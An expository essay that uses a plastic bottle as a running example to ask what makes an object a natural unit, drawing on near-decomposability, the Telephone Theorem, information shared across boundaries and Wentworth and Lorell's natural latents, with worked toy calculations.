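Rigidity also takes time. When someone taps the left side of a bottle, the atoms there press on their neighbours, which press on theirs, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound in the plastic. That speed is roughly the square root of stiffness divided by density. For PET, with a stiffness of about 3 × 10⁹ pascals and a density of about 1,380 kilograms per cubic metre, it comes to about 1,500 metres per second. Sound at that speed takes

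$$\frac{0.07\ \text{m}}{1500\ \text{m/s}} \approx 47\ \text{microseconds}$$

to cover the bottle's width of 7 centimetres. In an empty bottle the disturbance has to go round the wall, which is 11 centimetres and takes about 73 microseconds. Until it arrives, the right side hasn't moved, and nothing about its motion reflects the tap.

The crossing time is only a lower limit, because a thin wall also flexes. A tube of the bottle's width and wall thickness wobbles in and out about 45 times a second, though the base and shoulders of a real bottle make it stiffer. After a hard knock, the two sides may move differently for a few hundredths of a second. People usually move bottles more slowly than that. In a tenth of a second, sound could cross the bottle's width about 2,000 times. The delay also grows with size. If someone pushed one end of a steel rod 100 kilometres long, the other end would stay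 still for about twenty seconds.

There is no span of time over which the left half behaves as a unit by itself, because the right half influences it before its own top and bottom have begun to move together. The half is 20 centimetres tall, so sound takes about 133 microseconds to travel from its base to its top. A disturbance from the right half reaches the far side of the left half in about 37 microseconds, because it has to travel only a quarter of the way round the wall.

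### Strong ties within, weak ties between

Herbert Simon and Albert Ando, who were studying economic systems, turned this comparison of times into a general theory. In *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* (1961), they call a system nearly decomposable if it consists of blocks with strong ties inside them and weak ties between them. Such a system behaves approximately like a set of independent blocks together with a simpler system that has one variable for each block.

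In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explains the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, and that each cubicle also borders one cubicle in the other room. The matrix below gives the rate at which heat passes between cubicles, per hour and per degree of temperature difference. Its rows and columns are A1, A2, B1 and B2.

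$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the rest are zero or small. If all the cubicles have the same heat capacity, temperature differences within a room shrink roughly as e^(−2t), with t in hours, and the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks as e^(−0.02t).

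Say the cubicles start at 30, 20, 12 and 10 degrees. After three hours, the two cubicles in each room are within 0.03 degrees of each other, but the rooms still differ by about 13 degrees. After 200 hours, the rooms differ by about a quarter of a degree. In the first few hours, each room settles almost independently of the other. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the temperature everywhere, because each room affects the other only through its average.

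If an imaginary line replaces the wall between the rooms, the four entries of 0.01 become 1. The difference between the two sides' averages now shrinks as e^(−2t), and differences within each side shrink at least as fast. There is no longer a period when each side has settled but the two sides still differ. During the first hour, one thermometer per side would be a poor substitute for one per cubicle, and soon afterwards a single thermometer would be enough for the whole building.

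The bottle's halves are like the two sides of that undivided room. Two bottles on a shelf are more like the rooms separated by a wall, since they affect each other's movements only weakly, through the shelf and the air. By the test of near-decomposability, the whole bottle is therefore a better unit than either half. Simon remarks that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although such systems are common in nature. A division picked at random will usually fail the test, so passing it is informative.

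The test can also pick out blocks nobody had in mind. Simon points out that the forces between molecules are generally weaker than those within them. The most tightly bound blocks in a plastic bottle are its long chain molecules, which tangle together and cross the imaginary plane between left and right. Dividing the bottle further by bond strength would therefore separate it into molecules rather than into left and right halves.

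The blocks also depend on which quantity the matrix describes. Heat takes about a day to spread along the wall from one side of an empty bottle to the other, but the wall is so thin that it exchanges its heat with the surrounding air in under a minute. Sunlight falling on the left half therefore hardly warms the right half. The temperature of each patch depends more on the air beside it than on the far side of the bottle. A bottle is a unit because of how it moves, and its temperature gives little reason to treat it as one.

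### The imagined cut

Two separate rigid bodies have twelve degrees of freedom, six each. Making them one body requires removing six, and six well-placed bars are enough. The cabin of a flight simulator stands on six adjustable struts because their lengths fix its position and orientation. The plane that divides the bottle passes through about 1.4 square centimetres of plastic, with some 3 × 10¹⁵ atoms along it. The attractions and chemical bonds across the plane provide far more than the six constraints needed to hold the halves together.

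*Algorithms for 3D rigidity analysis and a first order percolation transition* describes a procedure for finding rigid chunks in a network. The procedure starts with a few sites that can't move relative to one another and adds neighbouring sites until all those around the edge can move relative to the starting group. If we start anywhere in the left half of an empty bottle, the procedure crosses into the right half and stops at the bottle's surface. The left half is rigid, but it is only part of a rigid chunk, because the atoms just across the dividing plane are as firmly fixed to it as its own atoms are to one another.

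Requiring a chunk to be complete in this sense excludes the left half, but it also excludes some good units. A loose screw cap can only turn and rise along its thread, so a bottle with a loose cap has seven freedoms. Once someone tightens the cap, friction removes the seventh, and the procedure counts cap and bottle as one chunk. The procedure also never stops at the join between a mug and its handle. A twist of the hand frees the cap again, but freeing the left half of the bottle would require cutting or tearing the plastic, which is as strong at the imaginary plane as on either side of it.

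## Information across a boundary: why cutting the bottle costs more

Tests based on bonds exclude the left half of a bottle only if they include what lies beyond the dividing plane. We can measure the connection between the two sides of a boundary by how much information, in bits, we lose when we treat them separately. The loss is large when we can learn a lot about the matter on one side from the matter on the other.

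### One number for a whole gear

Wentworth often illustrates abstraction with a gear in a gearbox. A ten-gram steel gear contains about 10²³ atoms, so a full list of their velocity components has about 3 × 10²³ entries. Nearly all of this detail is thermal vibration, which doesn't help predict anything more than a short distance away. The exception is the gear's rotation speed. Once we know that, the motions of the atoms in one patch of metal give us no more information about a distant patch or the next gear.

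In symbols, information at a distance means that a summary f(X) of a chunk's state X predicts the state Y of distant things as well as X itself does:

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

For the gear, f(X) is a single number, at least if we only want to predict how things move. To predict the sound the gear makes when someone strikes it, we would also need to know about the vibrations.

We can also work out the rotation speed from a small patch of the gear by averaging the motion of its atoms. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth imagines patches of about a hundred atoms, which is too few for a single snapshot. At room temperature, an iron atom's thermal speed along any one direction is about 210 metres per second, while the rim of a gear 10 centimetres wide that turns ten times a second moves at only about 3. Averaging over a hundred atoms leaves an error of about 21 metres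 per second. To get the speed to within 1 per cent, we would need about 45 million atoms, but those would still form a tiny patch, a cube about 80 nanometres wide.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what happens to information as it passes through many layers of matter. He named it after the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is one bit, and each person passes it on wrongly one time in ten. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original, the tenth has about 0.008, and the twentieth has less than 0.0001. If nobody makes mistakes, the whole bit arrives, however long the line.

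To apply this to a physical object, we call its state M₀ and divide its surroundings into nested layers M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which affects the next only by direct contact. The information a layer carries about M₀ can't increase from one layer to the next, because it all has to pass through the layers in between. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and from then on each layer passes on nearly everything it receives about M₀.

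Leon Lang, who co-wrote *Natural Abstractions*, gives an exact version for quantities with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. He proves that

$$I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1})$$

holds if and only if there are functions of the two layers that agree with probability 1,

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

and that each retain everything their layer reveals about M₀. One can take f to be the probabilities that an observer would assign to M₀ after examining the layer. In a gear, successive layers of metal all turn at the same speed, so information about the speed gets through, while information about the vibration of one atom soon disappears.

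The layers need not agree perfectly at any stage, as another of Wentworth's examples shows. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old pieces every time. Each cut adds an independent error with variance σ². No new string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length in the nth generation differs from the original by an error with variance of only (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)σ². The errors largely cancel out because the number of copies doubles each time. Similarly, a rigid block differs from a loose chain because many routes connect the block's distant parts.

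The theorem does not show that the surviving information is small. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, points out that it holds even for a chain in which every layer preserves everything. Lang went further in a comment headed *Uncharitable Summary*, calling half of the result tautological and the other half the fact that one can't go on losing information forever. That seems a fair description of the mathematics. The more substantial claim is that noise and chaos physically destroy most details of ordinary matter within a few layers, and the evidence for it comes from examples such as gears and gases.

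The theorem also doesn't specify where to start. We can wrap layers around the left half of a bottle as easily as around the whole, and its pose will get through the layers just as well. For a gear, the half and the whole even have the same summary, because they turn at the same speed. Wentworth's claim that the world contains chunks with small summaries therefore leaves open how to choose among the many that qualify.

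### Pointing to a flower

Wentworth took up this question in 2020 in *Pointing to a Flower*. He imagines a simulation of a garden that models every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then keep track of that flower. It can't follow the molecules that were inside the boundary, because a living flower replaces most of its molecules. It can't watch a fixed region, because the flower may move. It can't search for something that looks the same, because the flower may wilt and its neighbours may look just like it. Even following a dense region of matter fails if someone submerges the flower in water.

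His solution is to treat the boundary as a surface in space and time and to ask how much information the summary of its contents must include. The argument has four premises:

1. Noise in the surroundings destroys most of the information about the flower before it reaches distant things, so they depend on the flower only through a summary f(X).
2. The flower's internal structure, such as the pattern of its veins and the arrangement of its cells, changes slowly. Its structure now is therefore good evidence about its structure later.
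3. If the boundary moves with the flower, this internal structure stays inside. The summary has to include the shape of the surface, which affects air currents and insects, but not the position of every cell.
4. If the boundary drifts off the flower, the later flower is outside it and counts as far away. The summary must then include all the details of the earlier flower that help to predict the later one.

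A boundary that follows the flower therefore needs a smaller summary than nearby boundaries that don't. Wentworth concludes that an object is whatever lies inside a boundary whose required summary is locally minimal, meaning smaller than that of any slightly different boundary. The minimum only has to be local because petals and cells are objects too.

A commenter objected that people can also point to, say, a particular cubic metre of air. Wentworth replied that people can point to the north half of a flower too, but neither is an object in its own right because neither has a locally minimal boundary. He added that no culture has a word for the north half of a flower, and that nothing well defined persists in either case. Five minutes later, "this cubic metre of air" could mean the same molecules or the same region of space.

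The remark about persistence works well for air but poorly for the left half of a bottle. Once we have said which plastic we mean, we can find the same plastic tomorrow. A boundary can follow it perfectly, so its scratches and tangled molecules stay inside, and the fourth premise doesn't apply to them. If the left half shares more information across its boundary than the whole bottle does, that information must be about something else the two halves have in common, and the obvious candidate is their pose. Someone across the room can see roughly where the bottle is, but the right half fixes the position of the left half far more precisely.

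Wentworth also considers strangely shaped boundaries. One that enclosed the flower and every particle that interacts with it might need an even smaller summary than the flower's own boundary, because it would also contain the flower's effects. To exclude such boundaries, he suggests scoring each boundary by its complexity plus the information in its summary. This penalty for complexity does not exclude the left half of a bottle, because describing a flat plane through the bottle takes only a few more numbers. A plain box containing the bottle and some air might even score better than the bottle itself, whose surface takes longer to describe.

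Whether a boundary is a local minimum also depends on which other boundaries count as slightly different from it. Another commenter suggested that the flower minus one cell would be a local minimum that nobody recognises as an object. If we can move the boundary only a fraction of a cell's width at a time, it probably is a local minimum, because cutting the cell in two would be worse than leaving it out. But if we can add a whole cell in one step, the complete flower is probably better. Wentworth accepted the example and replied that people could keep track of such a thing if someone pointed it out.

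The argument remains informal. Wentworth proposed testing it on a simulated wave, which leaves its particles behind as it moves, but the essay doesn't report such a test. The appendix to *Natural Abstractions* quotes a later update in which he says that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, "basically did not work". He also says that a different calculation, on an image-generating network, went quite well.

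### What counts as far away

The weakest premise of the flower argument is that we already know which things are far away. If we count only things more than a metre from the bottle as far away, the right half is never far from the left half, so we can ignore the information the two halves share. A summary of the left half then has to cover only its pose, shape and colour, and a summary of the whole bottle is about the same size. In that case the argument gives no reason to prefer the whole bottle to its left half.

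At the other extreme, we could count everything outside the boundary, however close. Each of the 3 × 10¹⁵ or so atoms along the plane through the bottle constantly jostles its neighbours on the other side. If each shared only a thousandth of a bit with them, the total would be about 3 × 10¹² bits. The bottle's outer surface touches the air and the shelf, so information would be shared across it in the same way. The few dozen bits needed to specify a pose would be negligible by comparison.

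A compromise is to ignore a thin layer on each side of the boundary. A layer a micrometre thick removes most of the jostling between atoms and leaves nearly all of the right half in place. The right half extends 3.5 centimetres from the plane, so some of it would remain even if the layer were about 3 centimetres thick. The bottle therefore has a better boundary than its left half whether "far away" means a micrometre or 3 centimetres, a range of more than ten thousandfold. This result is not completely objective, but an observer would have to choose an unusual distance to get a different one.

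Distance in metres is only a rough guide. Another commenter on the Telephone Theorem pointed out that light from a star reaches us in what seems like a single step. Wentworth replied that the light still passes through many layers of space, but that empty space preserves the information almost perfectly. *Pointing to a Flower* raises a similar problem with microwaves, which might reveal a flower's internal structure to an instrument several metres away. Wentworth classifies the microwaves as "nearby", arguing that noise will wipe out their information once they hit ordinary matter. This is reasonable as long as no detector picks them up first.

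Choosing a very large distance doesn't help either. *Natural Abstractions* points out that a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Most useful summaries apply at intermediate distances.

Wentworth later found a way to define the summary without choosing a sequence of layers. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he starts with the states of many patches of metal, discards the state of one patch, and draws a new one at random from the probabilities implied by the other patches. Repeating this many times with different patches soon erases the information about the original vibrations, but the rotation speed survives because it can always be recovered from the other patches. The method removes the need to choose what counts as "far away", but someone still has to divide the gear into patches.

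Wentworth accepts that observers have some freedom. He imagines a culture that has a word for the north half of a flower, perhaps because that half gets more sun, and says the subjectivity lies in which distant things people care about. For the bottle, we can make that choice explicit by listing the parts of a small world and counting everything outside the chunk.

### The cost of a cut in bits

Wentworth doesn't calculate how much information is shared across a cut through an object, but a made-up example shows how to do it. Suppose a bottle consists of eight parts in a row, and we consider only positions from left to right. The position of the bottle as a whole has a variance of 100 mm² (a standard deviation of 10 mm). Each part also jitters independently about its proper place in the bottle, with a variance of 1 mm². A table beside the bottle also has eight parts and the same variances,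 and its position is independent of the bottle's.

If all these quantities follow bell curves, the mutual information between two groups of parts depends only on their variances and covariances. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in bits is

$$I(X;Y) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\det \Sigma_X \,\det \Sigma_Y}{\det \Sigma}$$

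Here Σ_X is the table of variances and covariances for the first group, Σ_Y is the one for the second group, and Σ is the one for both together. The determinant, det, measures how widely the values in a group spread. For k parts of the bottle it equals 1 + 100k, because the shared position spreads them widely in one direction, in which they all move together, and the jitter spreads them by 1 in each of the others. The table is independent of the bottle, so its parts cancel out of the formula. The first k parts of the bottle therefore share

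$$I_k = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{(1+100k)\,\big(1+100(8-k)\big)}{801}$$

bits with everything else. For the left half, k is 4. Each half of the bottle has a determinant of 401, so the fraction is 401 × 401 / 801, or about 200.75. Its logarithm to base 2 is 7.65, and half of that is 3.82 bits.

| Parts of the bottle inside the boundary | Information shared with everything else (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
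| 1 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 3.82 |
| 5 | 3.78 |
| 6 | 3.62 |
| 7 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 0 |

Each bit of information halves our uncertainty. Without any other information, we know the average position of the left half to within about 10 millimetres. If we learn where the parts of the right half are, the uncertainty falls to about 0.7 millimetres, a reduction by a factor of 14, or 2 to the power of 3.82. We lose this information if we model the left half separately from the right half, but we lose none if we model the bottle separately from the table.

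The left half is thus a poor unit because too much information crosses its boundary. Leaving out just one of the bottle's eight parts puts 3.23 bits across the boundary, nearly as much as the 3.82 bits from cutting the bottle in half. In this example, any four parts give 3.82 bits, even if they alternate along the row, because all the parts are tied equally to the one position. In real plastic, neighbouring parts also share some of their jitter, so more information would cross the boundary of a scattered set than that of a compact half.

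Real bottles aren't completely independent of their surroundings. For example, people can see them. Suppose a camera measures the bottle's position with an error of 5 millimetres, and we count the camera's reading as part of everything else. The information shared across the bottle's boundary rises from 0 to 1.16 bits, while the information shared across the left half's boundary rises only from 3.82 to 3.83 bits, so the bottle still has the better boundary. The left half's figure barely changes because we can already work out its position more precisely from the right half than from the camera.

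The numbers also depend on how much the observer already knows. If we knew the bottle's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the two halves would share only about 0.001 bits, because measuring one half would teach us almost nothing new about the other. The bottle would still be just as much a unit, so the calculation should use the range of positions it might take over some period, not just what we know at one moment. With perfect knowledge in a fully predictable world, this measure would fail altogether, and we would have to ask what happens when someone pushes one part.

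*Natural Abstractions* raises the more basic objection that definitions of this kind depend on how we describe the system. In its example, two particles have correlated positions, but their centre of mass and the distance between them may be independent. Similarly, we could describe the bottle by the average position of its parts and seven numbers for their deviations from it. The average tells us nothing about the deviations, so a division between them separates no shared information. Wentworth has replied that physics acts locally, which favours variables that each describe one small region. That seems sufficient for the bottle, because cutting it divides space, and the average position isn't located in either half.

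### No cheap cut inside

A natural unit needs more than a low score for information shared across its boundary. If we draw the boundary around the bottle and the table together, nothing outside shares any information with what is inside, so the pair also scores 0. The same is true of the bottle together with any collection of things that are independent of everything else, such as the box of air that Wentworth's complexity penalty might favour. By this measure alone, the entire universe would be the best unit.

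Hu (2025) runs into the same difficulty in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*. He measures how many extra bits it takes to describe an agent's experience in two separate parts instead of as a whole. The extra bits come from information the two parts share, which gets described twice, and from anything in the parts that wasn't in the original. A good division needs few extra bits. But Hu notes that putting everything in one part and nothing in the other also brings the total close to zero, even though this division doesn't help us understand anything.

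A good unit should share little information with its surroundings, but it should also be true that however we divide the unit in two, the pieces share a lot of information with each other. The bottle and the table, taken as one chunk, fail the second requirement because they share no information with each other. For the bottle alone, the division with the least shared information separates a single part from the rest, and those two pieces share 3.23 bits. The table below compares both amounts for several chunks.

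| Chunk | Cost of its boundary (bits) | Cost of the cheapest cut inside it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0 | 3.23 |
| Left half of the bottle | 3.82 | 3.12 |
| Bottle without one end part | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| Bottle and table | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle and half of the table | 3.82 | 0 |

Of these, only the bottle has more information across an internal cut than across its boundary. The left half's parts share almost as much information with each other as the bottle's do, so we can't exclude it by looking at its inside alone. The bottle without one end part fails the comparison by only about a hundredth of a bit, which would be a worryingly small margin if this were the only evidence. But adding the missing part reduces the information across the boundary from 3.23 bits to 0, so the whole bottle is clearly the better unit.

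Tegmark (2014) proposed a similar pair of conditions in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, before Wentworth wrote about flowers. He observes that people see the ice cubes in a drink as separate objects because each is both fairly integrated and fairly independent, with parts more strongly connected to one another than to the outside. He defines an object's robustness as the energy per part needed to pull it apart, divided by the energy per part needed to pull apart the larger object that contains it. The ten types of object in his main example all have a robustness of at least ten. The left half of a bottle would have a robustness of about one, because pulling it apart and pulling the bottle apart both mean breaking the same plastic.

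Tegmark also measures integration in bits, as the mutual information across the "cruelest cut", the cut where that information is smallest. His results for a magnet show why a fixed number of bits won't work as a threshold. In a very cold Ising magnet, the parts share only the direction of the majority, so the mutual information across the cruelest cut is just 1 bit, even though the magnet is as tightly coupled as it could be. It makes more sense to compare the mutual information across cuts inside a chunk with that across its boundary than to require a certain number of bits.

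*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) sets two related conditions for a system's boundary. Outside influences must reach the interior only through boundary variables, and the interior must not be divisible into parts that evolve independently. The first condition is weaker than a low boundary cost, because it limits how influences enter but not how much information they carry. The second also rules out treating the bottle and table as one system.

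### When the bottle stands on the table

So far, the bottle and table have moved independently. If the bottle stands on the table, shifting the table also shifts the bottle. Suppose the table's position still has a variance of 100 mm², and the bottle's place on the table adds another 100 mm². The bottle and table now share about 0.50 bits. The left half of the bottle shares 4.32 bits with everything outside it, more than before because the bottle's position is less certain.

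The bottle is still a good unit, since any cut through it separates parts that share at least 3.73 bits. But the bottle and table together have also become a weak unit, because they now share 0.50 bits instead of none, and nothing outside shares information with them. Tegmark describes the world as a hierarchy of objects within objects, and the pair fits that description. Treating them as one thing is useful when someone carries the table into the next room, but not when someone reaches for a drink.

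If glue fixes the bottle's place on the table exactly, all sixteen parts share one position, and the information across the boundary around the bottle is 4.32 bits. That is more than 3.23 bits, the lowest value for any cut inside the bottle, so the bottle is no longer a unit by this test. People would still call it a bottle, just as they call the handle of a mug a handle, but they also know about its shape and purpose, while the calculation uses only position.

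Even without glue, a standing bottle's pose depends partly on the table's. If the bottle's base and the table top are both flat, the table fixes the bottle's height and stops it from tilting in either direction. Only three of the six numbers remain free, two for its place on the table and one for the direction it faces. While the bottle stands there, we can predict its height from the table's as precisely as if it were glued down. The two heights become independent only when someone picks the bottle up, so a calculation that includes height gives the expected answer only if it covers a period when someone might do so.

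## Natural latents: the quantities that all parts of the bottle share

In the toy model, the two halves of the bottle share 3.82 bits of information, but we can't tell from that number what the information is about. A natural latent is a quantity that we can work out from each part alone and that accounts for all the information the parts share.

Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with a drawing game. Alice covers a sheet with random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's should remember only the green lines, because all of them appear in Bob's picture and Alice's purple lines are unrelated to his. The green lines are therefore a natural latent over the two pictures.

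### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose we divide a chunk into parts whose states are X₁ to Xₙ. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know it:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

For two parts, the mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share once we know the latent Λ. For more parts, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average number of extra bits we would use if we described the parts as if the equation held exactly.

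Redundancy has two forms. In the strong form, every single part determines the latent, so Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for each i. In the weak form, all the parts except any one determine it. Writing X₋ᵢ for all the parts except part i, the errors are the smallest ε that satisfy

$$\text{strong: } H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } H(\Lambda \mid X_{-i}) \le \varepsilon$$

for every i. With only two parts the forms are the same. The bias of a coin over 1,000 flips shows how they differ with more. A single flip says little about the bias, so the strong form fails, but leaving out one flip hardly changes our estimate, so the weak form holds approximately.

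These definitions don't suit a pose, because a position with unlimited decimal places has infinite entropy. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell count the information about the latent that we lose by ignoring the remaining parts. The strong error is I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) and the weak error is I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ). They call latents that satisfy the entropy conditions deterministic, since we can calculate them from the parts. They call latents that satisfy the mutual information conditions stochastic, and these may contain random noise.

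### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the parts, and each part alone determines another latent Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′.

The proof for two parts is short. Each part determines Λ′, so we can calculate it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂) and always get the same result. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

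If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

In the earlier example of two batches of 1,000 flips, let Λ be the coin's bias and Λ′ the majority in the first batch. The first two terms on the right are zero and the third is 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the majority to within 0.058 bits.

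The theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. For example, the positions of all the atoms in the left half of a bottle also mediate between the halves, but they include the pose and much more. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. Whether the bottle is in the kitchen, for instance, is redundant over its parts, but the pose already includes that fact.

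It follows that any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they are the same up to relabelling. For example, temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit are the same latent. In a less obvious example from Wentworth and Lorell, any two of pressure, temperature and density form a natural latent over distant regions of a gas near equilibrium. The three possible pairs are the same latent because the gas law gives the third quantity from any two.

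Under the weak form of redundancy, the theorem's bound on the error grows with the number of parts, which would make the theorem useless if each of the 10²⁴ or so atoms in a bottle counted as a part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small parts into a few large ones, as with the two batches of flips.

### Translation between two observers

Wentworth and Lorell mainly apply the theorem to two observers, Alice and Bob, whose models of the world may have quite different internal structures. They agree on how to divide some of what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and they make the same predictions about both. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

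The "if" part follows because Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since we assumed that it mediates, it is natural.

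*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (May 2024) gives an example in which Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. If a researcher finds some activity inside the network that mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, that activity must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher can also estimate the activity from either batch alone, the activity contains the same information as the bias. The researcher can draw these conclusions without understanding the rest of the network.

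The guarantee is only that Bob's latent contains Alice's. Extracting it might take a long calculation, and Bob needn't have a separate concept for it. Wentworth and Lorell add that people would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

### The pose of a chair and of a bottle

In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell apply the two conditions to a wooden chair. Anyone who knows the chair's shape and the position and orientation (the pose) of one small piece knows roughly where all the other pieces are, so the chair's pose is redundant. They treat the small vibrations of different pieces as roughly independent given the chair's pose, so the pose also mediates between the pieces.

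Wentworth and Lorell find another natural latent over time. We can observe the chair's shape at any moment, and in a simple model the positions of its pieces at widely separated times are independent once we know the shape. They suggest that the chair is a coherent thing because it has both latents, a pose shared across space and a shape shared across time. The less either one holds, as when someone burns the chair, the less useful it is to treat the chair as one rigid object. They set aside sound and heat, which may need their own latents.

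The toy model from the last section lets us put numbers on the pose. Once we know the bottle's position, only the independent jitter of its eight parts remains, so the pose mediates exactly. The variance of the position is 100 times that of the jitter, so one part alone gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 (1+100) \approx 3.33 \text{ bits}$$

about the pose. All eight together give 4.82 bits, and any seven give 4.73, so leaving out one part loses about 0.10 bits. The pose thus satisfies the weak form of redundancy closely and the strong form only roughly, since a single part misses 1.49 of the 4.82 bits. A part of the table gives 0 bits about the bottle's pose.

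The exact average position of the eight parts doesn't work as well as the pose, because the average and the positions of seven parts determine the position of the eighth. The parts are therefore not independent given the average. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same problem with a die, where the exact frequencies of past rolls and all the rolls but one determine the missing roll. They avoid it by drawing the latent at random from its probable values given the parts. In the toy model, this blurs the average by about a third of a millimetre, enough to hide the last part's jitter.

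### The left half has the same latent

The bottle's pose is also a natural latent for its left half. The four parts on the left are independent given the pose, and each gives 3.33 bits of information about it. Observers who studied only those four parts would arrive at the same latent as observers who studied all eight.

This is a serious problem if natural latents are supposed to explain why the bottle is a unit and its left half is not. The translation theorem can't solve it, because the theorem identifies which quantity to track only by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts.

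Wentworth and Lorell write that many ways of carving up a system usually give approximately the same natural latent. This helps us find the quantity, because it hardly matters which patches of plastic we examine. But the latent alone can't identify the chunk, since a patch of the cap and a patch of the base have the same latent as the whole bottle.

One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics imagined the end result as a program in which one function divides the data into chunks and a second finds the natural latents over them. The theorems are about the second function. Another commenter expected the causal structure of the world to determine the chunks, making each one a small region of space and time. We would still need to know which of these regions to group into a bottle.

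### Collecting every part that reveals the pose

A natural fix is to use the latent to define the chunk. We first find a latent that a few parts share, and then collect every part of the world that reveals it on its own. The largest such set is the natural unit. This procedure is an inference from the theorems, which don't include it.

In the toy model, any two parts of the left half share a latent, the bottle's pose. Each of the bottle's eight parts gives 3.33 bits about the pose and each of the table's parts gives none, so any threshold between 0 and 3.33 bits picks out exactly the bottle. The left half fails as a unit because the bottle's other four parts reveal the same latent. The gap remains wide if the bottle stands on the table and moves with it, as in the last section's example. Each part of the bottle then gives 3.83 bits about the bottle's position, and each part of the table gives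 0.49.

The repair works only with the strong form of redundancy. The table below shows why.

| Set of parts | Information lost by leaving out any one part (bits, at most) | Information any one part gives alone (bits, at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of the bottle | 0.21 | 3.33 |
| Bottle without one end part | 0.11 | 3.33 |
| Bottle | 0.10 | 3.33 |
| Bottle and one part of the table | 0.10 | 0 |

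The weak form only limits how much information about the latent we lose by leaving out any one part. It therefore allows us to add a part of the table, since leaving that part out loses nothing. The added part doesn't disturb mediation either, because it is independent of everything in the bottle. We can even add the whole table if we let the latent consist of two poses, one for the bottle and one for the table. This pair mediates between all sixteen parts, and leaving out any one of them still loses only 0.10 bits. If we kept adding objects this way, the largest set under the weak form would soon include everything in the room. The strong form excludes the table because no part of it reveals the bottle's pose.

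The repair can be informative even though the latent and the chunk depend on each other. Wentworth and Lorell address the same circularity in defining "dog" by the general properties of dogs. They compare it to a standard clustering method, which guesses the clusters, estimates their properties, reassigns the data accordingly and repeats until nothing changes. Similarly, two equations that define x in terms of y and y in terms of x usually have only a few solutions, as long as they aren't the same equation written in two ways.

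The toy model has just two stable results, the whole bottle and the whole table. Starting from any two parts of one object, one round of the procedure gives that whole object, and another round changes nothing. A part of the bottle and a part of the table share no latent, so the procedure can't start from them. A commenter objected that defining dogs as a cluster of similar things merely replaces a choice of objects with a choice of properties, since we look at fur and genomes only because we already know about dogs. That objection has less force here, because someone who has never heard of bottles can still record where pieces of matter are.

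The repair has trouble with copies. The last section's camera gives only 1.16 bits about the bottle's pose, but a camera accurate to a millimetre gives 3.33 bits, exactly as much as a piece of the plastic. Its photograph would then count as part of the bottle. We could exclude the photograph on the grounds that editing it moves nothing, whereas pushing one part of the bottle moves the other parts. This test brings back the forces between the parts, which are not in the definition of a natural latent.

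For a loose chain, the answer depends on which link we start from. The first link's position is easy to estimate from the second link but hard to estimate from the twenty-fifth, so the set of links we collect has no clear cutoff. The bottle has a clear boundary because its parts are all about equally informative, while the parts of the table are much less informative.

### When no natural latent exists

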